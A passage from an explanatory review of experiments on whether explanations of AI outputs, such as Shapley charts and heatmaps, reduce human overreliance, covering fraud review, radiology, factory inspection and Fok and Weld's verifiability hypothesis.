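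Researchers test this by giving people a model's outputs with or without explanations, asking for their own decisions and comparing these with the truth.

### Right and wrong outputs, followed or not

Reliance on a model is appropriate if people follow its right outputs and reject its wrong ones.

| | Person follows the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
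| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. This share can change while overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network classifies 80% of loan applications correctly, and an officer follows 85% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%. If explanations raise the two shares to 90% and 70%, her accuracy is still 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, but she now catches 30% of the network's mistakes instead of 50%.

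Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by outcomes. They imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same recommendation, where one borrower later defaults and the other repays. Under the table's definitions, following the recommendation is appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, though nobody could have told them apart. They prefer to call a loan officer's reliance appropriate if she follows the model whenever it is more likely than she is to be right. This is fairer to the officer, but researchers would have to estimate her chance of being right in each case, so most experiments use outcomes. The choice of standard matters less over many cases. If explanations make people follow more wrong outputs and no more right ones, their decisions are worse by either standard.

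### Eight kinds of Shapley chart

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the largest recent test of Shapley values in decisions, using their fast method to compare eight value functions. In the test, 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews. Five were professional fraud analysts, and 18 rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The cases came from five data sets, on card payments, two kinds of credit, income and the health of pregnant women.

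For each case, the screen showed the model's risk score and how it ranked among other scores. A bar chart showed the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high" restated them. Reviewers could also look up the person's data. They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. For comparison, some reviews had no explanation. The layout was always the same, and the order of the conditions was random.

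The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and differences between reviewers. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same as with no explanation. For clarity, it means the same as the average of all the charts.

| Value function | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Fixed baseline at the mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
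| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual, found by search | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Counterfactual, from past cases | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the charts reliably changed accuracy. Four of the odds ratios are above 1 and four are below, so nothing suggests that Shapley charts help in general. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain from one particular kind of chart. For the chart with the highest odds ratio, 1.19, the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. For a reviewer who would be right 75% of the time without a chart, that range corresponds to an accuracy between 71% and 84% with it.

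Oliveira e Silva and colleagues single out three charts that raised confidence substantially: the conditional chart, the counterfactual search chart and the chart with a baseline at the mean. An odds ratio of 1.58 means that a reviewer who would otherwise have reported strong confidence in 40% of cases reports it in about 51%. The chart that people found clearest did not raise confidence significantly.

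Standard quality metrics did not predict either of them. The chart based on past cases with a different outcome had the best insertion score and concentrated its values on the fewest features, but people tended to find it confusing. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and was the least clear. Reviewers were also less confident when a few features received most of the credit, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. The screen always showed four bars, so such an explanation may have looked like one long bar and three very short ones.

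The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but it does not show overreliance. Reviewers could have followed the same outputs and merely felt surer, and if they had been too unsure before, their confidence would now match their accuracy better. Testing for overreliance would require the share of wrong outputs that people followed with and without charts, which the paper does not report. It reports that reviewers were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). They may have followed the bad scores, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model.

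The models were logistic regressions and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about neural networks. Five of the participants were professionals, too few to show much about experienced analysts. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and has no obvious interest in finding that explanations fail to improve accuracy. The team published the data from the reviews.

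### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the model in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model and its explanations 75%, and the model alone 87%. When the model alone is more accurate than people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy.

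They therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as good as people. Participants had to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, which the model did correctly 84% of the time, and answer questions from a law school admission test, of which it got 65% right. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of words highlighted by LIME or a passage picked out by a human expert. For the test questions, it was a short argument adapted from a preparation book. Each condition had about 100 participants.

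Bansal and colleagues found that on beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted answer. No explanation, even one written by an expert, was significantly better than showing the confidence on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the model's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and mislead them when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, because people who saw such an explanation did about 5% better on the model's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that those mistakes were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on the model less.

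Van der Waa and colleagues reported a similar result in 2021 for a system that recommends insulin doses. Rules helped people understand the system slightly better, but neither rules nor examples improved their decisions. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in the United States with written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays. Some clinicians received predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in everybody over a certain age. These predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that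 was not significant. The heatmaps could reveal that a biased model had responded to something irrelevant, but they did little to protect clinicians from its errors.

Explanations written by language models may be persuasive in the same way. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they saw such explanations, but were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy did not improve because much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. People also distinguished right predictions from wrong ones best when they saw no explanation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

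Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, are consistent with this record. Schemmer and colleagues found in 2022 that people who saw an AI's predictions with explanations did better than people without AI, but no better than people who saw only the predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference. These averages can hide a few kinds of explanation that work, and *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes contrasting results for different styles. In one study it cites, on predicting incomes, showing similar examples raised accuracy when the AI was right, while lists of features tended to increase overreliance when it was wrong. But the gain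 from examples was measured against people who had no AI, so it may have come from the AI's answer.

### Making mistakes cheap to find

Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations often fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. People then either do the task themselves or accept the output. If an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, more people should check, and overreliance should fall.

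One experiment tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the error.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably reduce overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 × 50 cells), people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. People who received the same path in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it on the maze themselves relied on wrong answers as much as people without an explanation. In a small follow-up, the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned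 them one cent, so overreliance is partly a choice about effort.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were very favourable because every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible error. A real network can make a mistake without any visible error in its heatmap.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps on people doing tasks close to their own jobs. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and about half also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound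 cases that people passed and the share of faulty ones they caught.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

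Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy significantly in both experiments, and neither group took longer over its decisions. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can help experts. With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more of the correct outputs and overruled more of the wrong ones.

The radiologists, by contrast, found no more lesions with heatmaps but became more accurate by raising fewer false alarms, because they followed the AI more often when it was right. The heatmaps did not help them notice the AI's mistakes. They overruled slightly fewer of its wrong outputs with heatmaps than without, though the paper gives no significance test for this difference.

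The figures for overruling the AI are based on very few images. Its reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. If it had made different mistakes, the workers' result could have been less impressive or the radiologists' result better.

### Can people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld propose a single reason for these results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that knowing how the model arrived at the answer is much less useful. They compare verifying an answer to checking a path drawn through a large maze, which takes seconds even though finding the path takes a long search.

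The same kind of explanation can let people verify an answer on one task but not on another. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that states this in a reliable encyclopedia, the reader can be sure that the answer is right. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the classification could still be wrong, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

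Fok and Weld support the hypothesis with a list of 29 earlier results. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. For example, they classified the short arguments for the law school questions as not allowing it, although a careful reader could, at least in principle, check such an argument against the question. If the experiment had shown a benefit, someone might have classified these arguments differently.

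The maze experiments support the hypothesis if it is about how much effort checking takes. The written and highlighted paths both contained everything people needed to find the error, but only the highlighted one helped. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree.

The factory results, published after the list, fit well too. The workers had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, so they could compare the coloured area in both to see whether a component was missing. Untrained people recruited online also improved, by 6.3 percentage points compared with the workers' 7.7. This makes sense if the heatmap mainly showed people where to compare the two pictures.

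The radiologists' results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a suspicious shadow, but she still has to decide whether it is a lesion. If the AI overlooks a lesion, the heatmap may mark nothing near it. The hypothesis therefore correctly predicts that heatmaps would not help much with the AI's mistakes, but the radiologists' accuracy rose anyway. Whether this contradicts the hypothesis depends on how accuracy is measured. With heatmaps, the radiologists' balanced accuracy was slightly above the AI's 82.2%. In plain accuracy, which counts every image equally, the reported figures imply about 79% for the radiologists and 90% for the AI. By that measure, the heatmaps only brought the radiologists closer to the AI's higher accuracy, which could happen simply because the heatmaps persuaded them to follow the AI more often.

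The Shapley charts for fraud cases fit the hypothesis, because a chart may show that an unusual amount raised the risk score, but the reviewer can't tell from this whether the payment was fraudulent. An insulin rule likewise gives the conditions for a dose without showing that the dose is safe. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a heatmap could show that the model's reason was bad, but not what the right diagnosis was. Fok and Weld point out that even this warning is unreliable, because a model can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one.

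On balance, the hypothesis accounts for why explanations rarely help people catch a model's mistakes, but not for every gain in accuracy. A stricter test would have independent judges rate, before anyone sees the results, how easily people can check each answer. Researchers could also vary how easy the answers are to check while keeping the model and task the same, as the maze experiments did.

If the hypothesis is right, a bank should expect different results from its two networks. Nobody can verify a prediction that an applicant will default, because the event lies in the future and depends partly on chance. At most, the officer can check a fact given in the explanation, such as a missed payment that the applicant disputes. The flag on the payslip concerns something that has already happened, so if a heatmap marks the net pay, the officer can redo the subtraction or phone the employer.

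She could do this even if the heatmap were unfaithful, for instance if it happened to mark a forged digit when the network had responded to a smudge. Fok and Weld accept this and argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness.
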